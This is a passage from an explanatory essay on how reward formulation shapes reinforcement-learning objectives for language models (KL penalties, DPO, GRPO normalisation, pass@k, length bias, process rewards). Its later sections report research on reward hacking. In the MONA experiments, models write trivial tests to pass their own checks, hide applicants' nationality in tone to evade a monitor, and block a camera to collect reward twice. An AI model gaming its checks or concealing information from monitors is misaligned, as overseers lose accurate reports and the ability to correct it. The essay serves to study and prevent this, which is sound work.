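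A designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen. This again averages the reward, now over what the agent doesn't know. Each policy keeps its expected return, but both buttons now give a reward of 0.5, so the agent appears to lose nothing by not knowing which button is right.

The essay's solution is to reward only differences that some experiment could reveal. It defines a state by the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action, and requires the reward for a mixture of states to be the average of their rewards, weighted by their proportions in the mixture. It proves that there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can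 find out by weighing one of each.

Experiments can destroy what the agent is trying to produce. In another of the essay's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window, and opening the shutter wrecks whatever is inside. The agent can look occasionally to check its methods, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to preserve the paperclips. The courier can run a simple experiment by trying to hand over the parcel, since the photograph and the far bank look the same until then.

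## How reward formulation changes the training objective of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful or better at mathematics and programming. The model receives a prompt x and produces a response y, and a scoring rule gives the response a single number, r(x,y). The rule may be an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

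*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Choosing a token always leads to the same next state, so there is no need to average over possible next states. The final state contains the whole response, so even a reward that depends only on the state can express the score. The choice between R(s), R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') therefore makes little difference here, at least until the model uses tools whose replies are uncertain. How the training algorithm transforms the score before using it matters much more.

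Training on a reward model usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))],

where the second average, the *KL divergence*, is zero at the start and grows as the model changes. The penalty keeps responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. It also makes the scale of the scores matter, as it did for the Boltzmann-rational courier: doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

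Liu, Chen and colleagues omit the penalty when a fixed rule checks the model's answers, because the rule doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. *Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, found that the penalty mainly hindered training.

### Terms that depend only on the prompt

In a one-step task, adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the score is potential shaping. It doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. In a conversation, however, the model's first response influences the user's next message, so a bonus for user messages that contain "thank you" would reward the model for responses that lead users to thank it.

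*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) built a training method, DPO, on this freedom. The usual procedure at the time was to fit a reward model to people's comparisons of two responses, then run reinforcement learning on it. DPO skips the reward model:

1. Under the penalty, the best policy for a reward r is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
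2. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. The standard model of comparisons says that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x), which nobody can afford to compute, cancels.
4. What remains is a formula for people's choices in terms of the policy alone, and ordinary supervised training can fit the policy to it.

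For example, if β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the policy implies that people prefer the first response to the second 80% of the time.

A term in the reward can affect how noisy training is even if it doesn't change the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that reinforcement learning can have very noisy gradients without a term that centres the rewards, which is why most algorithms subtract a baseline.

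### Dividing by the spread of the scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from a group of G responses to the same prompt. Each response receives the advantage

A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Subtracting the mean reward of the G responses sampled for a prompt from each response's reward does not change the objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is equivalent to subtracting the mean reward of the other responses, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G. If the algorithm makes no further adjustment, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms.

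The division looks just as harmless, since it treats all responses to a prompt alike. But multiplying a prompt's scores, unlike adding to them, changes how much that prompt counts relative to others. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the resulting aim. For pass/fail scores and large groups, the argument is short:

1. Let p be the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly. The expected score is p, and its gradient is ∇p = E[(r − p) · ∇log π(y | x)].
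2. The standard deviation of a pass/fail score is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's expected update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).
3. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)).
4. By the chain rule, the update is therefore the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

Over many prompts, GRPO increases the average of 2·arcsin(√p) rather than the average of p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result and notes that, in practice, a group of responses gives only estimates of p and the spread in the formula. The derivation also leaves out *clipping*, a limit on how far one batch of responses can change the policy.

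Weighting the responses in other ways produces other objectives. The table shows how much weight each objective gives to a small improvement in p for a hard, a medium and an easy prompt.

| Treatment of pass/fail scores | Aim for each prompt | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
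| Divide by the variance instead | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Train on correct responses only, with equal weight per prompt | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO thus gives equal weight to hard and easy prompts, and less to medium ones. Suppose a change to the model raises one prompt's success rate from 1% to 6% and lowers another's from 50% to 43%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 24.5%, but GRPO's objective rises from 0.89 to 0.96. A loss on an easy prompt can also outweigh a larger gain on a harder one. If one prompt's success rate falls from 99% to 90% and another's rises from 30% to 40%, the average rises from 64.5% to 65%, but GRPO's objective falls from 2.05 to 1.93.

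The effect is weaker in small groups. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of the G responses are correct, the update is the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this multiplier is squared. A group of eight with one correct response therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% without the division. When G is two or three, every group with both correct and incorrect responses has the same standard deviation, so the division changes only the size of the steps.

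A group in which all responses are right, or all wrong, produces no update. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, about 66% of groups of eight responses produce no update. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates for one model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the simulated prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so the simulation could not show gains on one prompt coming at the expense of another.

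Liu, Chen and colleagues call the effect a difficulty bias and recommend removing the division. Large experiments suggest that removing it makes little difference to final performance. *Magistral* reports no significant effect on test scores or response length. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), whose experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the whole batch's spread and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, and the team chose the batch's spread because it was marginally better and doesn't favour any prompt within the batch.

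Davis and Recht argue that all these objectives have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, and they see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. Models usually fall short of that optimum, however, and an average test score can hide a shift in performance from prompts of medium difficulty to easy and hard ones.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

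A user can sometimes try several responses and keep the best, for instance by running each program against a set of tests. Performance is then measured by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a prompt with success rate p. The derivative, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, is the weight on a small improvement in p. With eight attempts, this weight is 5.6 at a success rate of 5%, 0.06 at 50% and almost zero at 95%. Unlike GRPO's objective, pass@k therefore gives almost no weight to prompts that are already easy.

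Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, study what this kind of aim does to an agent that is uncertain about its rewards. In their example, one of two options pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the first is the good one with probability 0.75. With one attempt, the best policy always chooses the first option. With two, the best policy chooses it with probability q, where q maximises

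0.75 · [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.25 · [1 − q²].

The chance of at least one success is highest at q = 0.75, where it is 81%, compared with 75% for always choosing the first option. No reward that scores each attempt separately could make this mixed policy strictly better than both fixed choices, as with the courier serving two villages.

The same calculation applies to a language model that knows two methods but can't tell which one a problem needs. Suppose the first method solves three-quarters of a set of problems and the second solves the rest. Compared with always using the first, mixing the methods can raise pass@2 from 75% to 81%, but it lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 75% to 62.5%. A developer whose users see only one response should therefore not train on pass@2, even though the same behaviour maximises both measures when the model can reliably solve every problem.

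Nishimori and colleagues tested their method on games, where it worked best with an effective number of attempts between 1.2 and 1.4. They didn't test language models. Training language models on the best of several attempts makes an accurate checker more important. If 5% of a model's responses are wrong but pass the check, a set of eight contains at least one such response 34% of the time.

### Dividing by the length of the response

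GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. The correct gradient is a plain sum over tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Dividing this sum by the response's length keeps long responses from counting for more, but it is equivalent to dividing the response's advantage by its length.

Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, each with an advantage of +1, and two incorrect ones, each with an advantage of −1. In each pair, one response has 100 tokens and the other has 500. Dividing each advantage by the number of tokens gives 0.010 for the short correct response, 0.002 for the long correct one, −0.002 for the long incorrect one and −0.010 for the short incorrect one. The update therefore favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the incorrect ones.

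Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that this bias partly explains why responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a trend many people had taken as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics using GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect responses much shorter, without loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. All five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined also divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

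Later measurements suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model:

- In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers to 100 school mathematics questions from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212.
- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found long incorrect responses and unstable training in one small base model, but stable training in a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied more in length, so the division gave them more unequal weights.
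- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

Training on incorrect responses seems to be an important part of why outputs become longer. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses.

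Only some growth in length is an artefact. *Magistral* varied the weights of a trained model and found that the average reward rose with the logarithm of the average length, for lengths between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. A designer who removes the bias should therefore still expect responses to grow if longer reasoning helps the model.

### Scoring each step

A score for the final answer, called *outcome reward*, does not show which part of a long solution went wrong. Many developers therefore score each step, which they call *process reward*. Whether this changes the training objective depends on how the step scores add up.

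Suppose an evaluator estimates, after each step, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The estimates are 0.4 for the prompt alone, then 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and the final answer is correct, for a result of 1. If each step's score is the change in the estimate, the scores are +0.1, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. They add up to 0.6, the result minus the first estimate. This is potential shaping with the estimates as potentials, so maximising the total score is equivalent to maximising an outcome reward. The last step's score must use the actual result, just as a potential must be zero where a run ends.

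If the evaluator scores each step from 0 to 1 for correctness and the algorithm adds up the scores, the model learns to pad its solutions. Five steps at 0.9 each give 4.5, but restating each of them once raises the total to 9. Averaging the scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.75, but adding four trivial steps with perfect scores raises the average to 0.875 without repairing the bad step.

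Step scores can speed up learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between learning from outcomes alone and learning from feedback on each step can be exponential. Scores that telescope, so that they sum to the outcome minus the first estimate, help only if the algorithm uses them step by step. If it gives every token the response's total score, as GRPO does with an outcome reward, subtracting the group mean removes the first estimate and leaves only the outcome.

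Partial credit also provides more feedback, but it changes the training objective. Most training on programming tasks gives 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, whereas partial credit gives the fraction of tests passed. Suppose one model's programs always pass nine tests out of ten, while another's pass every test 80% of the time and none otherwise. Partial credit ranks the first model higher, with an average of 0.9 against 0.8, but pass/fail scoring gives it 0. *Magistral* compared the two rules on a model with 24 billion parameters over 250 steps. With partial credit, training was faster and discarded a third as much data, but the final score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was 2% lower. *Magistral* suggests that partial credit may have reinforced incorrect solutions.

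### Passing the check without doing the task

A language model may raise its measured score without doing the task better, like the cleaning robot that covered dirt with a rug. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned score for mathematical solutions as the reward. Correct responses scored lower the longer they were, from 0.92 among the shortest to 0.61 among those just under the length limit. Trained on this score, the model shortened its responses by 35%. The researchers then applied three increasingly strong corrections for length, and response length changed by −4%, +13% and +34% respectively. In one run, the model's result on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 21.2% to 16.2% over training.

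The reward was a continuous score that varied among equally correct responses, so the model could always increase it by changing the length of its responses. A pass/fail check removes this incentive because it gives equally correct responses the same score. However, a check of the final answer alone also gives full marks to a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer.

When a model earns rewards over several steps, it can also learn to use an early step to make later rewards easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for thoroughness. It then wrote a program, which was scored by the fraction of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial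 tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

This result arose because the second score depended on tests the model had written itself and training added the two scores together. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get a first score of 0.9, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so training reinforces trivial tests, although the first score alone does not favour them.

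This setting is deliberately simple. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. But the mechanism requires only an early step that can make a later score easier to earn, so it doesn't depend on the model being weak.

### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), stops adding up the scores. Each action is trained only on

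r(s,a) + approval(s,a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The discount factor is in effect 0, so later rewards have no influence on earlier actions. In the example above, trivial and thorough tests both get 0.9, and the model no longer gains from writing trivial ones. An overseer who also considers thoroughness can give it a reason to write thorough ones.

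In MONA, the overseer's approval takes the place of the value function. If that approval equalled the true expected reward from later steps, MONA would favour the same actions as ordinary training, including the trivial tests. MONA protects against a plan only if the overseer doesn't foresee the extra reward from the plan or refuses to give credit for it.

In the programming experiment, MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training, but its programs did better on the thorough tests. This held across ten runs of each method, and both methods had access to the same scores.

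In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for applicants from one country than for those from another. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

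The monitor's penalty had little to do with why the model hid nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it rarely did so openly during training.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. The run ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original data. Agents trained the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval blocked it in 0% of runs and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

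The protection disappears if the approval depends on the action's actual results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring the copy's decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to make a decision that scored well. The overseer should therefore judge whether an action seems useful without looking at its results.

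Because overseers are imperfect, Heath tested approval from a classifier trained to recognise intended behaviour and camera-blocking. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned so little would rarely manage to block a camera anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

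Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to learn plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have found it. They therefore recommend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but not for current systems, because people can still mostly detect and correct their reward hacking.

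MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also make an action look more useful to the overseer than it is. Shorter steps make this cheating easier to spot, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.
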